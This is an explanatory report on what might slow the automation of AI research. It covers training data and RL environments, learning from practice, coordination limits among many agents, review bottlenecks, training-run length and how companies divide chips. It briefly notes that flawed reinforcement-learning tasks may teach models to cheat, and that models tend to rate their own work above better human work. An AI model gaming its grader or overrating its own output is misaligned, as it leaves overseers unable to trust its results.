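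A company can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which researchers call distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation can save a company that is catching up a lot of compute, but somebody has to train the larger model first. Forethought says that models often learn less well from purely artificial text than from a mixture that includes human writing, and thinks limits on good text are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.

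### Better data or better algorithms

Better data may also explain much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs vastly better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to training data that is more plentiful and much closer to the skills people test. As further evidence, he notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from AI laboratories.

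Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes almost exactly this experiment, using public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

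These two gains overlap considerably. Multiplied together, they would give a factor of 44, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The runs were also tiny, using a ten-millionth of the 10^26 operations a large modern run might use. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering probably helps them more than large ones, and some design improvements matter only at scale. The result therefore supports Millidge's view for small models but doesn't settle whether it holds for the largest.

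Cunningham and colleagues set against Millidge an estimate that most algorithmic progress makes data go further, in which case a shortage of data need not hold models back. The estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the study behind the 22,000-fold figure that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain. It starts from a standard formula for how badly a model predicts text:

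L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treated each year of progress as if it had increased N and D by some percentage, and estimated the two percentages from more than 200 model evaluations. Better use of data accounted for 16.8 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and better use of parameters accounted for 2.1 per cent. Larger models and more text accounted for the rest.

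This estimate contradicts Millidge much less than it seems to. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether an algorithm learned more from the same text or the text was better. Some of the 16.8 per cent could therefore come from the better data Millidge describes. Anson Ho has since moved towards Millidge's view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that most of the gains plausibly come from better data, with a few scale-dependent innovations also important. He is not sure that this explanation fits the numbers, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and artificial data still found very fast progress.

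If Millidge is right, forecasts that extend past algorithmic progress may be too optimistic, since a company can gain only so much from sorting the same web pages. But data work may be easier to automate than inventing new architectures. Ryan Greenblatt observes that many of the past improvements seem like ones an automated researcher could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. If so, agents could speed up the main source of past progress, provided they have enough chips to run the comparisons.

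### Practice tasks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its scored attempts at tasks, needs a different kind of data. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader. The model attempts the task in an environment, which determines which actions the model can take and what effects they have. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI, describe a copy of the Airbnb website where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. For coding, the environment can be a software project with a known bug, and the grader can be the project's tests.

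AI companies build some environments themselves and buy others. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 specialist suppliers and puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for faithful copies of complex products such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, enough to buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

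Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* supposes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $480, or $2,400 over five training runs. Mechanize concludes that data and compute are complements, so saving money on tasks wastes compute. Mechanize sells tasks, and a laboratory with its own chips may pay much less than $15 per million tokens, but the basic point is sound because a flawed task uses as much compute as a good one and may teach the model to cheat.

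Tasks also become less useful as models improve, so each better model needs a new supply of harder ones. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, and a model learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while a model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time has only a 6 per cent chance. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time.

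AI can produce some of these itself. It can write many mathematics problems and keep those whose answers check out. It is less reliable at building whole environments, and one researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless, buggy websites people had generated with AI. Several interviewees said the hardest part was maintaining quality as production grew. They could find experts, but had trouble managing them, checking their work and making sure they weren't having a language model do it.

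### Records of how researchers work

Published papers teach research poorly because they present the experiment that worked but usually leave out the abandoned ideas and the reasons for abandoning them. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) makes the general point that raw data omits the trial and error through which experts reach their results. This gap in coverage affects skills including the judgement that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations.

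Companies could fill the gap by recording researchers' screens, paying them to explain their decisions, or building practice tasks for every part of the job. Outside AI research, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Nobody has published a price for comparable records of AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public estimates of what laboratories spend on data of any kind. The biggest drawback might be that researchers would have less time for research.

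AI could write its own demonstrations by reasoning about a problem for much longer than usual. Forethought expects this to help, partly because AI companies can observe in-house how their models fail at AI research, which they can't do for most jobs. But someone still has to recognise which demonstrations are good, and models may be poor judges, since there is evidence that they rate their own work above better human work.

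Forethought accepts that data bottlenecks might significantly delay the automation of AI R&D. How long the delay lasts depends on whether reinforcement learning on some research tasks improves performance on others. If it doesn't, companies will have to construct data for most of the workflow.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects a long delay. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, he argues that AI research combines many skills people learn only through experience, from designing experiments to coordinating dozens of projects. Much of that knowledge is unwritten, and some would have to come from studies nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. He suspects a company would need months of recordings to begin, that the first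 attempt would fail, and that learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. Such problems could add several years.

Reed's example is less relevant to research on algorithms, which doesn't require AI to learn to make chips. His account of failed first attempts is more persuasive, and it fits the experience of Peter McIntyre. McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which supplies environments to several leading AI companies. It needs experts in attacking AI systems to write its tasks, and the supply of good ones is limited. McIntyre warns that suppliers who go too fast will "just produce slop". He has a commercial interest in customers valuing careful work, but Barber and Denain heard much the same about quality control from other suppliers and their customers.

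### When a new technique has no examples

Forethought argues that if AI learns to do AI research as well as people, it may then lose some of this ability because of its own discoveries. Today's models can work with the Transformer because their training data includes a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, the next model will have only a few AI-written papers to learn from. People can often learn a new idea from a few papers, but current models need many varied examples. AI could therefore fall behind human researchers on the methods it invented, even if it still matches them on older ones.

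Forethought calls this problem a "paradigm tax". A company can do the extra work of having AI generate many examples for each new technique, or of developing models that learn from fewer examples. It can avoid this work by ignoring promising techniques that are too unfamiliar, but that also slows progress.

Data quality is a related problem. So far, companies have improved their data mostly by drawing on what people already know, through better filtering, expert demonstrations and tasks built from existing software. Once AI exceeds the best human researchers, it will have to create better examples than any person could supply. Forethought thinks this is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but expects it to be harder than copying experts.

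Forethought nonetheless expects progress to keep accelerating, because the handicap is about the same at every stage. Suppose each new generation of AI would otherwise take half as long to develop as the one before. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, each still takes half as long as the last. The argument depends on the delay shrinking along with the rest of the step, as a comparison with a fixed delay makes clear:

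| Generation | No delay | 50 per cent longer | Three extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

With a fixed delay, the steps still get shorter but can never take less than three months, so the acceleration fades. A proportional delay is plausible if AI writes the new examples, since faster AI would write them faster. A fixed delay is more plausible if people have to supply or check the data, or if generating it takes a set amount of computing time and the company can't quickly add chips. Forethought also expects the tax to disappear once AI learns as efficiently as people do. It would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole acceleration, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

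### What the two sides dispute

Forethought and the sceptics in Transformer's article both expect that AI will need new ways of learning, and both think missing data could slow the automation of research. At that first stage, they disagree mostly about how long the delay would be. Reed expects several extra years, while Forethought says the delay could be significant but doesn't estimate it.

They disagree about whether automated researchers could remove the need for large amounts of data in each field. Forethought thinks they could develop a method of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. It thinks this method would work in most fields, just as the Transformer began with text and later worked for images and sound. A method can work for two tasks even if a model trained on one of them is bad at the other. Reed doubts that even very good automated researchers will help much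 in inventing new paradigms. Patel suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field.

No experiment has tested whether AI can invent such a method. Epoch AI came closest when it had agents try to invent a post-training technique, but they fell well short of a recent human result. Forethought's argument concerns much stronger systems, so present evidence can do little to confirm or refute it.

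### Learning from their own attempts

A model that improved with practice would need fewer records of other people's work. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test based on the obscure board game Earthborne Rangers. Models played the same segment 10 or 30 times and could take notes, but only the last fifth of their games counted. An experienced player had achieved 20 of the 21 possible objectives.

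The models' scores stayed roughly flat, far below the expert's. They kept making the same tactical mistake of pursuing objectives while ignoring threats that shortened the game. They also explored little, although most games were just practice and the best deck of cards might score twice as much as the worst. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later, more detailed guide helped more.

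Epoch AI then changed the test to measure learning more directly, by comparing models that had eight practice games with models that had none. It counted the better of two scored games in each case. In July, the models with practice scored the same or worse. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI has also found that more capable models take better notes and gain more from practice.

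High scores alone are weaker evidence of learning. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, but Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (Ou and Yen, 2026) attributes this to one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has now banned. Without the card, Astra's average is still above that of the median human player. Finding the card was a legitimate achievement, since the best human player had also used it, but it let Astra skip much of what the test was meant to measure. According to an outside audit in July, the note-taking set-up probably held models back, so the early flat scores may have understated what they could learn.

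*EdgeBench* gives a more favourable picture of some of the same models. Its agents spent at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in fields such as science, software and mathematics. Average scores rose along a predictable curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve tracks the best score so far, which can't fall, so some of the rise could come from luck over many attempts. But agents that kept their experience outperformed agents that started afresh, which is better evidence of learning. Among models released since September 2025, the speed of learning doubled roughly every three months.

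Feedback may explain much of the contrast between *EdgeBench* and EBR-bench. *EdgeBench* agents could submit work to a hidden judge and receive scores or comments, while the board-game players in EBR-bench had to discover which objectives counted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed in the test's unfamiliar games. So models can now learn from practice, but open-ended research remains harder because its feedback is slow and often ambiguous.

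Notes from practice also help only the agent that has them, unless the company adds them to the next model's training data. EBR-bench measures learning within a series of games, but it doesn't show whether a later model could learn the same lessons from the notes.

### Data from deployed products

AI products can continuously supply tasks for training new models. When someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the project's history contains the faulty code, the request describes the goal, and the tests can show whether the fix worked. The user then accepts, edits or rejects the change. With permission to use these records, a company can restore the old code, give a new model the same request and grade it with the same tests. Barber and Denain report that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use its customers' data to build training tasks. A better model attracts more users, who generate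 more tasks for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues include such a feedback loop in their model, but nobody has published the figures needed to estimate its strength.

Coding suits this loop unusually well. A software project is relatively easy to restore to an earlier state, whereas training a model on office work often requires a copy of an entire application. There is no automatic test for a lawyer's memo, and the client's reaction may come weeks later or never reach the AI company. The revenue from coding products gives companies another reason to start with coding. Coding data still have flaws, since users can accept bad code and badly designed code can pass tests.

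Access to the data is another limit. Forethought notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data, because those customers fear that a model trained on their expertise would also serve their competitors. Forethought expects AI companies and their customers to agree on high prices or on models reserved for the customer that supplied the data. Some companies may still refuse access. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over an agent that shops there.

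AI companies don't have this problem with their own researchers. Anthropic used its staff's sessions with Claude to find the 129 detours in its test of research judgement. A session in which a researcher stops an agent, explains what is wrong and chooses another experiment contains some of the reasoning that published papers leave out. A laboratory could collect part of the missing data from thousands of such sessions, without having researchers wear cameras. The supply would shrink as agents improved and researchers corrected them less often.

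## Coordination, review and waiting time

A company with plenty of chips and training data could run thousands of agents at once, but it would still have to give them different tasks, combine their output and wait for the slowest steps to finish. This overhead grows with the number of agents, so a thousand agents do much less than a thousand times the work of one.

### Why output grows more slowly than the number of agents

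Duplication is the simplest reason. Suppose a team has 100 equally promising ideas, and each agent picks one at random without consulting the others. Ten agents will test nine or ten different ideas on average. A hundred agents will test only about 63, and a thousand can't test more than 100. Copies of the same model may do even worse, since they tend to choose the same ideas.

Agents can avoid duplication by keeping one another informed, but that takes work too. *The Novelty Bottleneck*, which builds partly on Brooks's law of 1975, treats communication overhead in mixed teams of people and AI as growing with the square of the team's size. Ten team members form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. Managers can reduce the number of conversations, but then the work has to wait for the managers. Some steps also have to happen in order, such as running an experiment and then analysing it,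 which limits the speed-up from adding agents (Amdahl's law).

Economists often combine these losses in a single exponent:

Y = N^λ

In the equation Y = N^λ, N is the number of agents, Y is their output as a multiple of one agent's, and λ (usually between 0 and 1) measures how well they can work in parallel. At λ = 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of agents, so 100 agents produce 10 times as much as one, and each agent contributes on average a tenth of what it would produce alone. Doubling the team's output takes four times as many agents.

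| λ | Output of 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 126 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

This exponent, λ, is low when researchers get in one another's way. It is easy to confuse with σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which is low when extra researchers cannot easily make up for a shortage of chips.

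Estimates of λ from human research may be too low for AI. A growing field often has to recruit less able people, which reduces output per person, whereas a company can copy its best agent as often as it likes. But people have a variety of backgrounds and habits of thought that copies of one agent lack.

When λ is low, making agents faster helps much more than adding more of them. At λ = 0.5, one agent that works ten times as fast contributes as much as 100 agents at normal speed, provided it never has to wait.

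### A limit on how many researchers a project can use

The formula has no upper limit. Under it, even at λ = 0.5, a trillion agents would do a million times the work of one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that adding enough researchers could not plausibly make research go arbitrarily fast.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a project to double a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they can't finish it in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, most of the extra engineers would have nothing useful to do.

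In Trammell's model, research is therefore limited by whichever is scarcer: raw inputs, such as researchers and chips, or "parallelization technology", the means of dividing, coordinating and combining their work. Anthropic's agent teams are an example. Typically one agent splits up a project, gives the parts to other agents to work on at the same time, and combines the results. This lets a project make good use of more compute at once. In Anthropic's study of weak supervisors, the agents also shared findings as they went, so they could build on one another's results instead of repeating them.

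Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. A sudden jump in the number of agents could reverse that. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 agents and tools that can coordinate up to 10,000. If the number jumps to 200,000, the laboratory has a hundred times as many agents but only five times as much useful research effort. Further progress then depends on improving the tools, which is a research problem with the same limits.

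To predict whether acceleration would sustain itself, forecasters often ask whether algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. If so, they infer that automated research would keep speeding up, because better algorithms would supply more automated researchers. Trammell argues that they also need to know how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with research inputs, the usual forecast holds. If it falls behind them but still improves faster than the technology being researched, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

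Trammell also gives several reasons why the limit might matter less than this suggests. Agents may be far easier to coordinate than people, because a new agent can start with the same weights and context as an existing one and can read the team's code and experiment logs without years of education. Switching from human to automated research could therefore bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers a project can use. If the laboratory's tools could coordinate 100,000 agents instead of 10,000, its useful effort would grow 50-fold.

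Companies can also make each agent smarter without having to coordinate a larger team, and agents presumably won't leave to found competitors. Their lack of variety is a severe limitation today. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so developers may eventually build teams that think in more varied ways than any human group.

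A company could not remove the need for coordination by using enough chips to run every possible experiment and keep the best result. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each storing a single bit, which could take 2^(10 trillion) different forms. Just storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

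Trammell makes a convincing case that forecasts should include a limit on parallel work, but does not estimate that limit. A fixed limit is also a simplification, since a real team would probably gain less and less from each additional agent rather than suddenly gain nothing. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much better coordination tools raise that number. The fixed period matters because research also slows down as the easy ideas run out, and a longer experiment could make the two effects hard to separate.

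### Review and supervision inside AI companies

At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck. The company expects engineers to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and spend that time reviewing instead. This won't remove the bottleneck if Claude's output grows faster than the time available for review. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would need eight hours to review eight times as much at the same speed.

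Anthropic has responded by having Claude review code too. An automated reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before anyone can merge them. In Anthropic's test on past incidents, it would have caught about a third of the bugs, all of which had got past the checks in use at the time.

The result is weaker evidence that Claude could replace human reviewers. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and each one takes up somebody's time. The company says that some of the world's best engineers wrote the code, and Claude may be worse at finding bugs in its own code. Also, if a company produces eight times as much code with the same rate of serious bugs, an extra check that removes a third of them still lets through more than five times as many as before.

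Supervising agents takes time in much the same way. Suppose an agent works for an hour and then needs ten minutes of a researcher's attention. One researcher can keep seven such agents busy and deal with six pieces of work an hour. If the agents become twice as fast, each needs attention after half an hour, so the researcher can keep only four busy and still deals with six pieces an hour. The researcher would get more done only if the agents needed less attention for each piece of work or did larger pieces between checks.

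The bottleneck at Anthropic extends beyond code. Staff who work with highly capable models have produced far more ideas, tools, simulations and new initiatives than the company can pursue. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

Other coordination burdens have eased. OpenAI researchers now ask colleagues for technical help less often, and staff report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, which used to be a significant bottleneck.

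*The Novelty Bottleneck* applies Brooks's distinction between accidental and essential complexity to AI. The distinction helps explain why some of these burdens have eased while others have grown. Accidental complexity comes from the tools people use, such as a misconfigured cluster, which agents can often fix. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself. Choosing among too many promising projects is an example, and agents make that choice harder when they generate more projects. Code review involves both kinds, since a reviewer has to catch slips and judge whether the change was a good idea.

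Researchers who ask an agent instead of a colleague may become less aware of each other's work. One Anthropic employee described work as a "gift economy of small favors" that created some mutual awareness, and called each request to Claude a lost chance to collaborate. If researchers learn what other teams are doing partly by helping them, fewer requests could eventually lead to more duplicated work. The employee's account is one person's impression, and neither company has published evidence that this happens.

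### How long training runs take

Even a perfectly coordinated laboratory has to wait for its models to train. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months. In each step of pretraining, the model processes a batch of text and adjusts its weights, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights. More chips can process a larger batch at once, but beyond a certain size larger batches help little. A laboratory can shorten each step by using faster chips, but not by adding researchers.

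Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that companies can choose shorter training runs if AI progress speeds up. They are answering the objection that progress could never become very fast if every generation of AI needed three months of training before it could help design the next. A company choosing the length of a run weighs the value of finishing early against the price of compute and the benefits of a larger run. If progress were very fast, a model could be out of date by the time it finished training, so the company would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs.

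Better algorithms would make shorter training runs possible. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company's training becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could keep the run at two months and put the whole gain into a more capable model, or it could cut the run to about 20 days and use the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. The shorter run would have a third of the effective training compute, so its model would be less capable than one trained for the full two months. Cutting a three-month run to one day in this way would use up a 90-fold efficiency gain.

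Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress. His rough central estimate is that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software must double in efficiency five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which uses one more doubling. Acceleration therefore requires six doublings instead of five and takes about 20 per cent longer. In a much more aggressive scenario, it requires two doublings instead of one and takes twice as long.

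Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which the delay is much longer. It starts when AI has just automated the research, with software improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025, and ends when capabilities approach infinity. In reality, capabilities would reach another limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of progress | Months without retraining | Months if the first run takes 30 days | Months if it takes 100 days |
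|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, mainly because the model starts with long training runs when research is already very fast. In the 20 per cent estimate, by contrast, companies have already been shortening their runs as research sped up. The spreadsheet also gives half of the compute to retraining, so some of the delay may come from having less compute for research rather than from waiting.

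The lower estimate seems more relevant if automation continues to arrive gradually, as it has so far. Long runs also may not always be necessary. Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models in about four days each by using all the chips it had at the end of 2025. This would have interrupted everything else, and a single run might not have been able to use so many chips efficiently. But the calculation suggests that a company's priorities, as well as technical limits, determine how long it waits.

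Davidson's estimates depend on developers being able to spread training over enough chips, and he warns that retraining could otherwise cause a much longer delay. An efficiency gain that reduces the number of training steps shortens a run directly, but one that reduces the computation in each step saves less time if the chips already spend much of the step exchanging data.

Companies can also improve an existing model with better prompts, better tools or short periods of additional training, all of which can take effect sooner than a new pretraining run. Davidson leaves these improvements out of his estimates but thinks that large ones could allow very fast progress. Nobody knows how much they could improve a model before a company needed to train a new one.

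### Researchers who work fifty times as fast

Automated researchers could be more numerous, faster and better than human ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies to help readers judge how much this would speed up research. All three have the same total compute, equivalent to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

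| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that has hired quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year at a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Besides faster thinking, the 50-fold speedup includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination and for giving easy tasks to weaker models.

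SlowCorp has far less time and fewer researchers than NormalCorp, and none of its researchers are outstanding. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that gaining speed, numbers and quality should help about as much as losing them hurts. AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

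They discount the extra researchers heavily. In the formula above, their assumptions correspond to a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and about 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The fivefold increase in staff then multiplies research labour by 3.1, and the 50-fold increase multiplies it by only 3.2. They do not discount speed in this way, so working 50 times as fast counts as 50 times the labour.

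Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, in which the pace is proportional to labour^0.55 when compute is fixed, the extra researchers alone would make progress about 1.9 times as fast, and the extra speed alone about 8.6 times. Together they would make it about 16 times as fast, before any allowance for quality. This is close to the guess of 20 but doesn't independently support it, since both the formula and the guess are Greenblatt's. The calculation does show that nearly all of the expected acceleration comes from speed and quality, so even severe coordination problems wouldn't eliminate it.

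Researcher quality is harder to compare. A few brilliant researchers may matter a great deal, but increasing their number to 200,000 may add little. SlowCorp loses all of its best people, whereas AutomatedCorp only gains more people as good as NormalCorp's best. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this asymmetry, and also that people may achieve unusually little in a week because starting a project takes time. That would make SlowCorp look worse than its loss of speed alone justifies.

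NormalCorp may also have found a good balance between staff and chips, so moving away from it in either direction would be inefficient. A wheat farm, for example, would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but not much more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference, because the compute used in AI research has already grown more than 10-million-fold in about 12 years without research stalling.

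One reply imagines aliens who work 50 times more slowly than people and have only median researchers. The aliens could argue that they already use their chips well and that researchers as fast and capable as human ones would hardly help. If SlowCorp would fall far behind, the aliens would be wrong. So anyone who thinks the benefits of speed run out just above the human level needs specific evidence about AI research.

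But SlowCorp may be a misleading starting point. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, but its methods were designed for a company with 2,500 per researcher. It couldn't finish an ordinary pretraining run in its one week. A company that had always worked under such conditions would have developed shorter runs and automated more of its experiments. It would probably still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less, so the expected gain from moving to AutomatedCorp would also be smaller.

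The comparison also leaves out waiting time. Taken literally, it would let AutomatedCorp spend five years on one training run, which no company could fit into a tenth of a calendar year without using far more chips at once. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore both this advantage and any trouble SlowCorp would have spreading its work over so many chips. Real automated researchers would have to wait for training runs, and to one working 50 times as fast as a person, a three-month run would seem to last twelve and a half years.

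Automated researchers could shorten the wait by working with smaller models. A commenter in the online discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for training runs of about 10^25 operations and do many experiments close to that size. This might mean using 1,000 times less training compute, which a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal pace would offset. At 20 times that pace, it would take about two and a half months. Another participant doubts that small models can teach researchers enough, and asks whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced today's reasoning models. If a model is too weak for a new method to have any effect, running the experiment faster doesn't make the result more informative.

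## How commercial incentives act on the constraints

The chips that automated researchers need for their experiments can also serve paying customers, so a company that sells access to its models has to decide how many to use for each. Its income from customers and investors determines how many more chips it can rent.

### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

A company with 100 blocks of 1,000 chips each can use them to serve customers, run research agents, run experiments or train its next model. In each use, the first blocks add the most value and each further block adds less. If one more block would add more value serving customers than running experiments, the company gains by moving a block from experiments to customers. It can keep gaining from such moves until the last block in every use adds the same value. Economists call this the rule of equal marginal value. The rule applies only to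 the last block in each use, so the four uses can still get very different shares of the chips.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the last block in each use is worth a fixed sum divided by the number of blocks in that use. The sums are $50 million a month for customers, $10 million for agents, $30 million for experiments and $10 million for training. The company does best with 50, 10, 30 and 10 blocks respectively, because the last block in each use is then worth the same amount, $1 million a month.

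| Situation | Customers | Agents | Experiments | Training | Value of the last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 | $1 million |
| The sum for customers rises by half | 60 | 8 | 24 | 8 | $1.25 million |
| The sum for agents doubles | 45.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 9.1 | $1.1 million |
| The sum for agents doubles and the sum for experiments rises by half | 40 | 16 | 36 | 8 | $1.25 million |

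When customer demand rises, the three research uses together lose a fifth of their chips. When agents become more useful, chips move to them from customers and experiments. If better agents also design better experiments, as in the last row, chips move from customers and training to agents and experiments.

Higher demand takes chips from research only if the company can't get more of them. If it could rent any number of blocks at $1 million a month each, it would rent 25 more for its customers, and research would keep its 50. If rival buyers pushed the rent up to $1.25 million, it would rent no more, and research would shrink to 40.

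The market in 2026 has looked more like the second case. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal analysis from the spring, which estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve was growing by a factor of three to four a year, while demand was growing by a factor of about ten. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Computing had become much cheaper, but usage had grown faster, so total spending kept rising. The same can happen inside a laboratory. If agents need half as many chips for each task, researchers may find more than twice as many tasks for them.

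The split between customers and research varies widely. Epoch AI has worked it out for three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and listing documents for two Chinese companies.

| Company | Period in 2025 | Revenue | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full year | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
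| Z.ai | January to June | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI, which has around a billion users, gave about half its compute to R&D in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. Across the four companies, those with more revenue used a smaller share of their compute for research. This is consistent with customers and researchers competing for chips, but four companies are too few to prove it.

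A company can't always move chips to where they are worth most. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developer may not control those chips, in which case it can't switch them to research. Differences between chips are another obstacle. Anthropic uses four kinds, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software the company spent years building to assign work among them.

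The company also has to guess what research is worth, because a customer pays this month while an experiment may pay off next year or never. A company short of cash will tend to favour customers, and one with plenty of investors' money can afford to wait.

### How sales pay for research

Over a longer period, revenue from customers can buy more chips for research than serving those customers takes away from it. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual AI companies.

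In their model, the strength of such a loop is the product of the responses along it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in capability raises revenue by 2 per cent, and that the company's compute and data grow in line with revenue. If 1 per cent more training compute improves capability by 0.3 per cent, and 1 per cent more data improves it by 0.1 per cent, the original improvement leads to a further one of 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8 per cent. A loop with a strength below 1 adds to growth but can't keep it accelerating by itself. If revenue rose by 3 per cent instead of 2, the strength would be 1.2, and the loop could keep growth accelerating by itself.

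Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate these responses. They leave the loop out of their main calculation, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect it to work more slowly than the direct effect of AI on research. They also assume that a growing company can buy chips without raising the price much. That assumption is hard to defend for the largest developers, since three of them already used perhaps a quarter of the world's AI compute in 2025.

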